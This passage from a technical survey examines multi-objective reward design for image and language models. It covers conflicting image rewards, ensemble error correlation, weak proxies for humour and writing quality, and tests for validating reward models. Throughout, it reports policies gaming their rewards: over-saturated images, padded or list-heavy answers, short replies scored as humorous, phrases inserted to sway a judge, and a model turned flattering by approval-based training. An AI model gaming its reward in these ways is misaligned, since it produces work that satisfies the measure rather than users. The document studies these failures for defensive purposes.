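| One reward at a time | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.976 |
| All three, GRPO | 0.280 | 0.339 | 0.771 |
| All three, Liang and colleagues' method | 0.277 | 0.313 | 0.924 |

Every score was lower after joint training than after training on that score alone. The researchers attribute this to partial conflict between the rewards, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Each training prompt came with one type of reward, and the joint run was no longer than the single-reward runs, so each reward probably guided only about a third of the joint training.

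Liang and colleagues also add up the three scores, which puts their method ahead of GRPO by 1.51 to 1.39, although neither policy dominates the other. The lead comes entirely from GenEval, which has by far the widest range. If each score is instead measured as a share of the gain from single-reward training, both methods average about 77%.

### Faults that several scores miss

Hong and colleagues trained another image generator, Janus-Pro-1B, and tracked eight scores during training. One of their rewards was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are recognisable. Training on it produced simple scenes centred on the objects, and scores for aesthetics and human preference fell. Training on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that another generator's HPS score kept rising while its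 images became severely over-saturated at around step 160.

Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still over-saturated. They also had faults that appeared under every reward the researchers tried, such as duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one normal picture and one with such a fault. HPS gave the normal picture the higher score in only 53% of pairs, and ImageReward, the best existing score, did so in 68%. Grounding DINO scored both pictures the same in 143 pairs, since a deformed racket is still recognisable as a racket. Adding HPS to Grounding DINO could therefore do little to discourage these faults, although the two scores measure very different things.

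### Independent and shared errors

Suppose a good image has a quality of 0.6 and a poor one has 0.2. A scorer usually gives the correct values, but in 10% of cases it overrates a poor image by 0.6. The poor image then gets 0.8 and ranks above the good one.

If training uses the average of two such scorers and their errors are independent, a mistake by one raises the poor image's average score only to 0.5, which is still below 0.6. The poor image wins only when both scorers are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. But if both scorers make mistakes because they score saturated colours too highly, they overrate the same images, and the poor image wins 10% of the time, as it did with one scorer.

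Training searches for images with high scores, so the chance of finding at least one poor image that outscores a good one matters more than the score's error rate.

| Poor images tried | One scorer, or two with shared errors | Two scorers with independent errors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Independent errors delay the problem without removing it, much as Liang and colleagues observed.

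The protection also depends on the preference weights. If one scorer has more than two thirds of the weight, its mistake alone raises the poor image's score above 0.6. The second scorer therefore protects against this mistake in the middle of a front but not at its ends. When both scorers give higher scores to saturated colours, changing the weights makes no difference anywhere on the front, as with the padded answer.

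Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a general formula for the error of an average. If each of $J$ scorers has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two scorers' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Averaging two scorers' ratings halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it if their errors are identical. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces the variance only as much as about 1.7 independent scorers would, and averaging a hundred reduces it slightly less than two independent scorers would.

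Checking where scorers disagree won't reveal an error they share. Two scorers that both reward saturated colours will both give a garish picture a high score. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the picture really is better, so developers need an outside measure of quality.

A developer who knows about a shared error can try to remove it from the scorers. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million human votes. During training, the researchers randomly altered the images' brightness, contrast and saturation, which made colour a less reliable clue to which picture people preferred. They combined this model with rewards for including what the prompt requests and leaving out unwanted additions, and a penalty for kinds of reward hacking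 they had already observed.

### Ensembles of reward models for text

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested the same defence on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used an ensemble, a group of reward models that all score the same quality, and trained its five small models on the same data with different random seeds. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the training labels and measured the true quality of the results.

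They combined the five scores by averaging them, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagreed. Under the second method, a response did well only if every model rated it highly. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%, though the plain average still led to over-optimisation.

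In reinforcement learning with PPO, the two more cautious ensembles reduced over-optimisation on their own but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

The test favoured ensembles in one respect, because the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so any systematic bias in the labels counted as true quality. Systematic bias in human labels could mislead every reward model in the ensemble.

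Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for the one with separate pretraining. More varied members helped, although the larger model was trained on the same preference data and might share some of the smaller models' errors.

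Even in the ensembles with separate pretraining, the reward models shared errors. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, roughly 50% of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality. When it was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, which reduces the risk of contradicting the source. In each case, the individual reward models encouraged the same behaviour as the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses are unlike any in the preference data.

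### Fewer but better rewards

Adding a reward can also make the results worse. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four rewards. CLIP and a newer score called ICT measure agreement with the prompt, while HPS and a newer score called HP predict human preference. On two collections of human choices between images, CLIP predicted the preferred image 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP each 88%. The high figures for ICT and HP call for some caution because both scores and one of the collections come from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers.

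Training on CLIP alone raised the CLIP score by 7.3% after 400 steps but lowered HPS by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. Ba and colleagues interpret this as an intrinsic conflict between the rewards. But they also found that over-optimising CLIP produces pixelated textures and blurred detail. A picture doesn't need these faults to match its prompt, so much of the conflict may come from errors in CLIP.

Their own method first generates 50 images for each prompt and finds the Pareto front among them. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards that front using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total distance. Each prompt has its own front because the highest score a good image can earn varies between prompts. A single high target for all prompts would push some images' scores beyond what good images can reach.

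Every 100 steps, the researchers used GPT-4o to check sample images for signs of reward hacking. If it found any, they removed the reward that caused the problem and returned to an earlier version of the model. They removed HPS at step 200 because of over-saturation and CLIP at step 600 because of pixelation, which left ICT and HP.

The table gives the share of images that scored better or worse than the starting model's.

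| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HP only | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| All four, equal weights | 26.6% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| All four, best of the weightings tried | 29.5% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Pareto-guided method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

The third row takes the best result in each column from four sets of weights. Training on HP alone improved more images on both ICT and HP than any weighted sum of the four rewards did. But the weighted sums reduced the share of images that got worse on every score.

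Ten human raters compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the Pareto-guided method to HP alone in 61% of comparisons, to the starting model in 76%, and to a weighted sum of all four rewards in 80%. The weighted sum did no better than the starting model against the Pareto-guided method, which suggests that its higher reward scores didn't make the images look better to people. However, the raters didn't compare the weighted sum with the starting model directly, and the four-point gap could be chance.

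The method may still have a shared error after removing HPS, because it keeps HP, and over-optimising HP also produces over-saturated colours, though less severely than over-optimising HPS.

### A new axis on the front

Hong and colleagues built a new reward to discourage the faults that other scores had missed. They built it from about 200 example images and a vision-language model, which estimates the probability that a picture has no unrealistic faults. They added the reward to their earlier training runs and evaluated the results with the WISE benchmark.

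| Rewards | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPS, artifact reward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| Grounding DINO, artifact reward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO, artifact reward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 |

Realism improved in every case. Aesthetics improved when the original reward was Grounding DINO but declined in both runs that included HPS. Part of the HPS policies' aesthetic score may have come from unrealistic effects such as exaggerated colour.

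On a chart of consistency and aesthetics alone, the policy trained on HPS and Grounding DINO dominates the one trained on HPS and the artifact reward, which therefore looks like a failure. Adding realism as a third axis puts the artifact-reward policy on the Pareto front and shows that the other policy gives up realism.

However, adding an axis can't remove a bad policy from the front. Apart from ties, a policy that is undominated on two axes remains undominated on three, whatever the third measures. If the new score is faulty, it can also add bad policies to the front. In the test with 202 pairs, Aesthetic Score gave the picture with the fault the higher score 58% of the time. If a generator of distorted images scored highest on that axis, it would count as Pareto optimal even if it were worse than another policy on every other axis.

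## Why humour and writing quality are harder to specify than correctness

People easily notice a distorted tennis racket, so about 200 example images were enough to start building a reward that penalises such faults. It is much harder to say what separates a funny reply from an unfunny one, or an original story from a competent one. Researchers who train on these qualities still need to score them, and the score may not measure the quality it is named after. Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity.

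### A joke detector as a reward

Research on multi-objective alignment often adds humour as an objective alongside helpfulness and harmlessness, and several studies measure it with the same small public classifier, *humor-no-humor*. mohameddhiab (2023), a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, released the classifier, which is a version of the compact language model DistilBERT further trained to tell jokes from other texts.

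The Hugging Face page for the *humor-no-humor* classifier describes its training data only as "a joke/no-joke dataset". The sections on intended uses and training data contain only the words "More information needed". In the training log, each pass through the data took 1,677 steps of 16 texts, so the dataset had about 26,800 texts. Another Hugging Face user started a discussion to ask which dataset it was. The choice of non-jokes matters because if they were, for instance, news headlines or encyclopedia entries, the classifier could do well by recognising a casual tone, without learning much about humour.

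Rewards-in-Context seems to have introduced the classifier to this literature in early 2024, and later studies adopted it. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) used it to plot fronts of harmlessness against humour. The paper's method dominated both rivals in all of these comparisons, although its results for harmlessness and helpfulness had been mixed. This shows that the method is good at raising the two scores, but it is evidence about humour only if the classifier measures humour.

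*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) used the classifier on three tasks. It reports an F1 score of 0.95 for humour, and an accuracy of nearly 0.8 for the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models. (F1 is high when a classifier finds most of the jokes and raises few false alarms.) The humour classifier has an easier task, because it only has to tell jokes from other texts, while the other two models have to choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. Its higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that humour is the best measured of the three objectives.

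Predicting how funny a joke is seems to be much harder. The Hugging Face user iamahmadyasin trained another small model, *humor-roberta-base*, to predict how many upvotes jokes received on Reddit. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.42 with the actual scores. Upvotes also depend on when someone posts a joke and who sees it, so not all of the error is due to the model.

Training a chatbot also requires the classifier to score text very different from the text it was trained on. In *You Told Me That Joke Twice*, Baranov, Kniazhevsky and Braslavski (2023) trained humour detectors on each of several English datasets and tested them on the others. The detectors did well on their own dataset, but their performance on the others varied widely. An F1 score of 0.95 on a joke dataset is therefore weak evidence that the classifier can judge an assistant's replies.

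### What the humour–helpfulness front measures

Lee and colleagues describe humour in three ways. They introduce the objective as wit and levity. In the prompt they give the policy, humour means "keep it brief and casual", with quick clarifying questions or playful asides. In describing the reward models, they note that the classifier favours brief, casual replies over long explanations. Only the first description is close to what most people mean by humour.

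Lee and colleagues' prompt describes helpfulness as a thorough, professional reply with plenty of facts. A policy can therefore follow both instructions by moving between long, formal replies and short, casual ones, even if it never makes a joke. Removing these descriptions from the prompt made the front worse, especially for humour and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues link this to a stronger conflict between the two objectives, but their figures show more disagreement between harmlessness and helpfulness. Another possible explanation is that "brief" and "thorough" are easy instructions to follow.

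The conflict between humour and helpfulness was measured in the same way as the one between harmlessness and helpfulness. The humour and helpfulness rewards ranked 35.6% of response pairs in the same order on BeaverTails and 38.3% on HH-RLHF, compared with 50% for unrelated scores. The rank correlations were −0.431 and −0.351, respectively.

Length alone could produce a conflict of this size. If the humour score has a correlation of $-a$ with length, the helpfulness score has a correlation of $b$, and the two are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is $-ab$. Values of about 0.66 for both $a$ and $b$ would explain the whole conflict on BeaverTails, and values of about 0.59 would explain it on HH-RLHF. Weaker links with length would explain part of it. Among replies of equal length, the remaining correlation is

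$$\frac{r + ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}},$$

where $r$ is the overall correlation. If $a$ and $b$ were both 0.5, the correlations would shrink to −0.24 on BeaverTails and −0.13 on HH-RLHF. Researchers could find the real figures by comparing only replies of similar length.

The next table shows an invented example of how such a front can arise. The humour proxy gives 0.3 points for a joke and 0.7 for brevity, and the helpfulness proxy is accurate.

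| Reply | True humour, helpfulness | Proxy humour, helpfulness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Thorough answer with a good joke | 1, 1 | 0.3, 1 |
| Thorough answer, no joke | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Short joke, little information | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.2 |
| Short casual remark, no joke | 0, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.2 |

The thorough answer with a joke dominates all the others on the true scores, so there is no trade-off. On the proxy chart, it shares the front with the short joke, and training favours the short joke once humour has more than about 53% of the weight. If the model can't write good jokes, only the second and fourth replies are available, and they still form a front, with humour scores from 0 to 0.7, although neither is funny.

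Some of the conflict between humour and helpfulness may be real. Lee and colleagues limited replies to 128 tokens, so a joke left less room for information. A joke can also spoil an answer to a serious question. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026), training on humour alone lowered the helpfulness score to about −0.8 or −0.9. But a low score can mean that users lost useful information, or only that the replies became shorter.

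The humour axis also affects comparisons between training methods. On BeaverTails, the hypervolume of Lee and colleagues' method was 12% higher than the best rival's for harmlessness and helpfulness, and 27% higher for humour and helpfulness. They later used held-out scorers to check only the harmlessness and helpfulness result, so the 27% advantage is less certain.

### A more careful attempt to reward humour

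*Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) describes an attempt to build a better reward for humour in ordinary conversation. The researchers designed it to resist manipulation by policies that produce nonsense or add cues that lead the evaluator to expect something funny. In one of their two approaches, an audience model estimated the probability that a conversation would produce laughter.

A fluency score detected shuffled text, but a later reward that combined several scores also rejected some witty replies and failed further validation. Jokes often rely on odd wording or a sudden change of direction, so a filter for nonsense may easily remove some of them too. The audience-scored part of the reward improved by 0.0092, short of the researchers' registered target of 0.015. Humour is hard to reward even for researchers who look for these errors from the start, so careless documentation can't explain all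 the weaknesses of the public classifier.

### Judging stories without the usual clues

Reward models for writing have a similar problem. WritingPreferenceBench (2025) contains 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, across eight genres, with human judgements of which text in each pair is better. It matches the two texts for length, correctness and factual accuracy, so a reward model can't choose the better one by looking for mistakes or counting words.

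| Type of scorer | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Reward models that output a score directly | 52.7% |
| Language models as judges, with no special training | 53.9% |
| Reward models that write out their reasoning first | 81.8% |

A typical reward model of the first type would pick the better text in 52.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Most reward models used in training are of this type, and they do much better on standard benchmarks, probably because the responses in those benchmarks often differ in correctness or other obvious ways.

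The result for the third type of scorer is evidence that people can reliably rank even well-matched texts, because it could not have reached 81.8% if the human choices were random. The scorer might still have found another surface feature that correlates with those choices, such as a more elaborate style.

### Creativity as novelty and appropriateness

Psychologists widely define a creative idea as one that is both novel and appropriate to its context. The Divergent Association Task, a common test of creativity, covers only novelty. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program turns each noun into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word, and measures the novelty of each pair as

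$$\text{Nov}(w_i,w_j) = 100\,\big(1-\cos(\mathbf e_i,\mathbf e_j)\big),$$

where $\mathbf e_i$ and $\mathbf e_j$ are the vectors for the two words. The final score is the average over all pairs of the first seven valid nouns.

Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, compared language models' scores on this task with those of 500 lists of random nouns. No family of models beat the random lists at any of the settings tested. Most families also scored higher when prompted to maximise the test score than when given the normal instructions. A policy trained on this score could therefore earn a top score by listing unrelated words.

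Their alternative adds a cue word. The model has to list nouns that differ from each other but are all related to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a list that included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". The appropriateness of a word is

$$\text{App}(c,w) = 100\,\big(1+\cos(\mathbf e_c,\mathbf e_w)\big),$$

where $\mathbf e_c$ is the vector for the cue. The researchers used random lists to set a minimum level of appropriateness, then compared novelty among the responses that passed it. Smaller model families were often the most creative on this measure, while more advanced ones gave more appropriate but less novel words. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that training and alignment may have moved models along this front.

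Part of the trade-off comes from the measure itself. Seven vectors can't all point towards the cue without also pointing towards each other. If their average cosine with the cue is $a$, with $a \ge 0$, their novelty can't exceed

$$\frac{700}{6}\,(1-a^2).$$

Even a perfectly creative writer could not exceed this limit, which is about 106 when appropriateness is 130, 87.5 when it is 150, and 59.5 when it is 170. How much of the measured front comes from this geometry depends on how close the models are to the limit.

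The "human-based" in the paper's title refers to the theory of creativity, while the scores come from word vectors. The researchers call their measure a pragmatic choice, not a complete account of creativity. It scores lists of single nouns, and someone who writes good lists may still write a dull story.

### Vague concepts and changing contexts

Some of these problems arise from the lack of an agreed definition, which let Lee and colleagues use three descriptions of humour. But even a good definition is not enough, because researchers still have to turn it into a measurement, and that step can introduce errors. Psychologists largely agree that creativity requires appropriateness, for example, but a popular test of creativity left it out.

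In their paper on contextual objectives, Zhou and colleagues call words such as "helpful" and "respectful" open-textured, meaning that their boundaries differ between situations. Helpfulness may mean doing what the user asks in a creative task, but admitting uncertainty when the user wants advice on an important decision. Humour also depends on context, since a remark that works among friends may be cruel at a funeral.

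The evidence from creative writing fits this explanation. On WritingPreferenceBench, individual models' accuracy ranged from 18.2% to 81.8% between genres, and larger models were not consistently better. A reward model may therefore be useful for one kind of writing and misleading for another, and a single average hides this. Context also changed the results for creativity. When the test had no cue, random words scored higher than every model family, even though the minimum level of appropriateness is meant to exclude them.

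### Raters with different tastes

People often disagree about humour and writing because their tastes differ. Suppose half the users like dry humour and the other half prefer slapstick, and both groups rate three jokes from 1 to 10.

| Joke | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dry | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Slapstick | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Bland | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A reward based on the average rating favours a bland joke that is nobody's favourite. That joke may still be the right choice for a comedian with a mixed audience, but a chatbot talks to one person at a time and could give each user a joke they would rate at 9.

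Pairwise comparisons lose even more information. Each joke wins half of its comparisons against each of the others, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives all three the same score. The scores are the same whether users are divided or have no preference at all. With the scores tied, any spurious feature can determine the outcome.

Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that annotators may disagree because of their expertise, culture or the norms of their field, and that averaging their labels discards this information.

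However, people disagree more about some attributes than others. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset (2024), annotators rated responses on five attributes and agreed more closely on helpfulness and correctness than on coherence, complexity and verbosity. Annotators can disagree about verbosity even though a program can count words exactly, because whether a response is too long depends on how much detail the reader wants.

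Measured agreement on an attribute can also be low because the responses barely differ on it. The usual statistics correct for the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each call 95% of responses coherent but choose them independently, they agree on 90.5% of responses, yet their corrected agreement is zero. Even careful raters can therefore get a low figure when nearly all responses are coherent.

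People can also agree about what a text is like and still disagree about whether they like it. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) created responses with particular values and styles, such as warm or cold and wordy or concise. Human checkers, who assessed style and values among other things, judged 98.6% of the samples valid on average and agreed with each other 95.5% of the time. People can therefore label warmth reliably even if some users dislike warm replies.

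### Surface features and missing checks

Ghate and colleagues also found that reward models, by default, gave higher scores to wordy and confident responses. When a user's values pointed to one response and their preferred style to the other, the models tended to score the one in the preferred style higher. The humour classifier favours short responses, so a front that combines the two kinds of score can show a conflict that comes only from their opposite length biases.

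Surface features are probably the best-supported explanation. WritingPreferenceBench removed differences in length and correctness, and standard reward models' accuracy was then close to chance. Disagreement between raters can't explain this result on its own, because another type of reward model predicted the same judgements far more accurately.

Errors in a proxy reward last longer when there is no independent way to find them. A mathematician can check a disputed answer by solving the problem again, but a researcher can only show a disputed joke to more people, who may share the original raters' tastes or habits. Training on user approval has the same problem. When OpenAI trained a model this way, its tests with users repeated the error in the reward.

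Some checks are still possible. Researchers shuffled text and found that a fluency score was necessary, and they gave random words to a creativity test and found that it was faulty. They did not have to define humour or creativity to do either. Tests like these can prove that a score is wrong, but a score that passes them may still measure the wrong thing.

### Splitting an objective into parts

One remedy is to replace a vague objective with several measurable ones. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest listing all the objectives of a task and repeatedly asking why each one matters. In a driving task, for example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, which a clock can measure. If no measure exists for an objective, designers should split it further. If a policy could exploit one measure, they should add others, so that satisfying all of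 them requires roughly the intended behaviour.

The method works best when the questions end in something observable, but one of their own examples ends in another subjective score. They reduce smooth driving to passenger comfort, then propose to measure it by passenger satisfaction. The same could happen with humour. A designer might want it because it eases frustration, then measure frustration by asking users how satisfied they are, which would bring back the problems of user approval.

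Shi and Knox assume that some set of measures captures each objective, and advise designers to redefine the objective if none does. For humour, this could mean accepting a narrower goal that is easier to measure, such as the use of wordplay. The designers would then have to label that axis of the Pareto front "wordplay" instead of "humour".

A person sets the weights by choosing between pairs of imagined outcomes. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining weights, so few questions are needed. No two questions test the same preference, so the answers can't contradict each other. But if several people answer and two of them have opposite tastes, their disagreement never appears as a contradiction, and the final weights depend on who answered which question. The framework's mathematical guarantees don't show that the chosen measures capture what people want.

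How designers combine novelty and appropriateness also matters. If they add the two scores, a very novel list can score well even if it has little to do with the cue. Nakajima and colleagues avoid this by setting a minimum for appropriateness, much like the gate that rewards brevity only in correct answers.

### Written rubrics

A rubric is another way to split an objective, and the earlier experiments with medical questions are good evidence that rubrics work in that field. Many medical criteria are fairly concrete, such as whether a response includes advice to seek urgent care.

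Criteria for humour are easier to satisfy without achieving the goal than criteria for correctness are. A rubric might ask for a set-up, an unexpected ending and a connection to the conversation, and a laboured pun can meet all three. If the designers add a criterion that the reply should be funny, the judge has to make the same subjective decision as before. The rubric does at least let people see which criterion produced a high score.

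Rubrics also take work to write and maintain, because different genres need different criteria and someone has to revise those criteria when a policy learns to exploit them, as happened with the written principles in Constitutional AI.

### Judges that reason before scoring

WritingPreferenceBench provides the strongest evidence here for reward models that reason before choosing. Writing a comparison of two stories first can draw the model's attention to character, structure or imagery. These models beat standard reward models by 29 percentage points, but the two types are also trained differently, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Ordinary language models acting as judges were only 53.9% accurate, which suggests that a general ability to read and discuss stories is not enough.

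The extra text slows training. A judge that writes 500 tokens about each 128-token reply produces about four times as much text as the policy. The benchmark also tests judges on texts that no policy wrote to please them. During training, a policy might learn to add phrases that sway the judge's reasoning, such as a remark that the next line is hilarious. *Comedic Fool's Gold* aimed for a reward that resists this kind of cue.

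### Different rewards for different readers

When tastes differ, developers can train a separate reward model for each group or give one model a description of the user. With either approach, the reward could favour a dry joke for one group and a slapstick joke for another. Experiments have also found that humour detectors do better when trained on individual people's ratings instead of majority votes.

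Ghate and colleagues tested the second approach with 288 invented user profiles. Each paired one of 18 sets of values from a worldwide survey with one of 16 combinations of style preferences. They had six reward models and language-model judges choose the response a given user would prefer.

| Information about the user | Accuracy of the best models |
|---|---:|
| None | 42% |
| Full profile | About 75% |
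| Only the relevant preferences | Over 99% |

A full profile included around 200 statements about values and four about style, and the models evidently had trouble finding the relevant ones. The 99% figure needs some caution, because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly when given just the relevant preferences. They also used GPT-4o to write the responses, so real users' choices would probably be harder to predict. The fall to 75% is still informative, because the models judged the same kind of pairs with more information to search through.

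Training a separate reward model for each group avoids the search but requires more data. If developers split 10,000 comparisons evenly among 20 groups, each group has 500, and the standard error of a 50% preference rises from 0.5 to about 2.2 percentage points. Developers also have to assign each person to a group, even though the same person may enjoy dry humour in one conversation and slapstick in another.

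Using a separate reward for each group also produces a separate Pareto front for each group. A single chart of average humour against helpfulness could hide the fact that a policy amuses one group and irritates another. Separate charts would show this, but a reward fitted too closely to each user's taste could encourage the kind of flattery seen in GPT-4o.

### How different correctness really is

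Checks for correctness are imperfect too, so the contrast with humour and writing quality is easy to exaggerate. A grader that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess, as happened in the brevity experiments. Similarly, software can pass every test and still contain a bug.

People can label some subjective qualities reliably. The HelpSteer2 annotators agreed fairly closely on helpfulness, while Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with their crowdworkers about helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement can therefore depend as much on how people collect labels as on the quality being labelled. Detailed guidelines may raise agreement, but this can happen because all the annotators apply the same simplification. If annotators were instructed that funny replies are short, they would agree almost perfectly, but their humour scores would still be wrong.

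Suspected errors are easier to resolve in a reward for correctness than in a reward for humour. A programmer who finds a bug can add a test for it to the reward, and other programmers will usually accept that the old reward was mistaken. If a comedian and an audience disagree about a joke, it may be unclear whose judgement the reward should follow.

Most writing tasks contain both kinds of objective. A program can count the lines of a sonnet, and a reader can check whether a story includes the character the user asked for. Developers can give these requirements exact rewards and keep human judgement for the rest, but a policy may then improve mainly on the easily checked parts, as the mathematics models did with brevity.

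## How to detect and validate a distorted front

Checking a front takes more work as a project goes on. Before training, a team can test its rewards on existing responses in a few hours. During training, it needs an independent score for many versions of each policy, and afterwards it may need thousands of human judgements. The early tests can rule out a bad reward, but only the later ones examine the responses that training produces.

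### Accuracy on held-out choices

Developers usually begin by measuring how often a reward model picks the better response in examples it didn't train on. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for this with 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

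Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench, which compares two responses at a time. Much of that gap could come from the format. If a model scores the good response above each of three bad responses 90% of the time, with independent errors, it scores the good response above all three only 73% of the time.

The benchmark predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several responses better than it predicts how well the reward model trains a policy. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results on other tasks. When they trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models, very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring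 reward models barely helped, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the policies trained on them.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the link under controlled conditions. They made ten reward models by randomly reversing different shares of the training labels. Each model in turn served as the gold reward model, and the other nine served as proxies. For each pair, they calculated

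$$\frac{J_g(\pi_p) - J_g(\pi_0)}{J_g(\pi_g) - J_g(\pi_0)},$$

where $J_g$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and $\pi_p$ and $\pi_g$ are the policies that result from optimising the proxy and the gold model. A value of 0.6 means that the proxy delivered 60% of the possible improvement.

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for PPO, but only about 0.15 for mathematics questions under PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. These proxies' errors were also unusually harmless, since randomly reversed labels don't favour any particular feature. The study therefore doesn't show how well accuracy predicts the damage from a systematic bias, such as a preference for length.

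Wen and colleagues found that ranking more responses per prompt improved the test's predictions, even with the same annotation budget. For PPO, comparing very good responses with middling ones also helped, which fits the earlier result that errors among the best responses are the most harmful.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Two reward models can have the same accuracy and still train a policy to behave very differently. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, and checked how often a correct choice came with an unsound reason.

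| Benchmark | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B, RRM-32B | Correct choices with an unsound reason: Qwen3-14B, RRM-32B |
|---|---:|---:|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1%, 74.7% | 40.0%, 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9%, 88.5% | 20.1%, 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2%, 65.1% | 36.9%, 62.4% |

Suppose a user says that a presentation went terribly. A judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but gives the sympathetic reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on that judge might learn to write lists.

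Lai and colleagues then trained the same Qwen3-8B policy with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Training a judge for accuracy alone can make its reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, this training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% but also raised its rate of unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. When the training also required a sound reason, accuracy reached 76.3% and the rate of unsound reasons fell to 29.2%.

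The evidence that unsound reasons caused the collapse is limited, because two judges can differ in many other ways. Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the reference reasons and checked whether each judge's reason matched them. It also had the lowest rate of unsound reasons in the study, which may be partly because it checked its own reasons against references it had written. A judge's written reason also may not be what determined its choice.

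### Edits with a known effect

A more direct test is to change one thing about a response and check how the score changes. The score should stay the same if the edit changes only the surface and fall if it damages the substance. Such stress tests also work on reward models that output only a number. When a front has several axes, the team should score every edit with every reward.

| Edit to a good answer about the benefits of yogurt | Helpfulness score should | Harmlessness score should |
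|---|---|---|
| Repeat the main points in other words | Stay the same or fall | Stay the same |
| Turn the paragraphs into bullet points | Stay about the same | Stay the same |
| Replace a correct fact with a harmless error | Fall | Stay the same |
| Replace the answer with a refusal | Fall | Stay the same |

The refusal edit could have revealed the yogurt problem before training. With the earlier penalising proxy, $p_2 = r_2 - 0.5r_1$, an edit that lowers helpfulness by 1 and leaves harmlessness unchanged raises the proxy's harmlessness score by 0.5. The team would then know the direction and size of the error, which it couldn't get from an accuracy figure.

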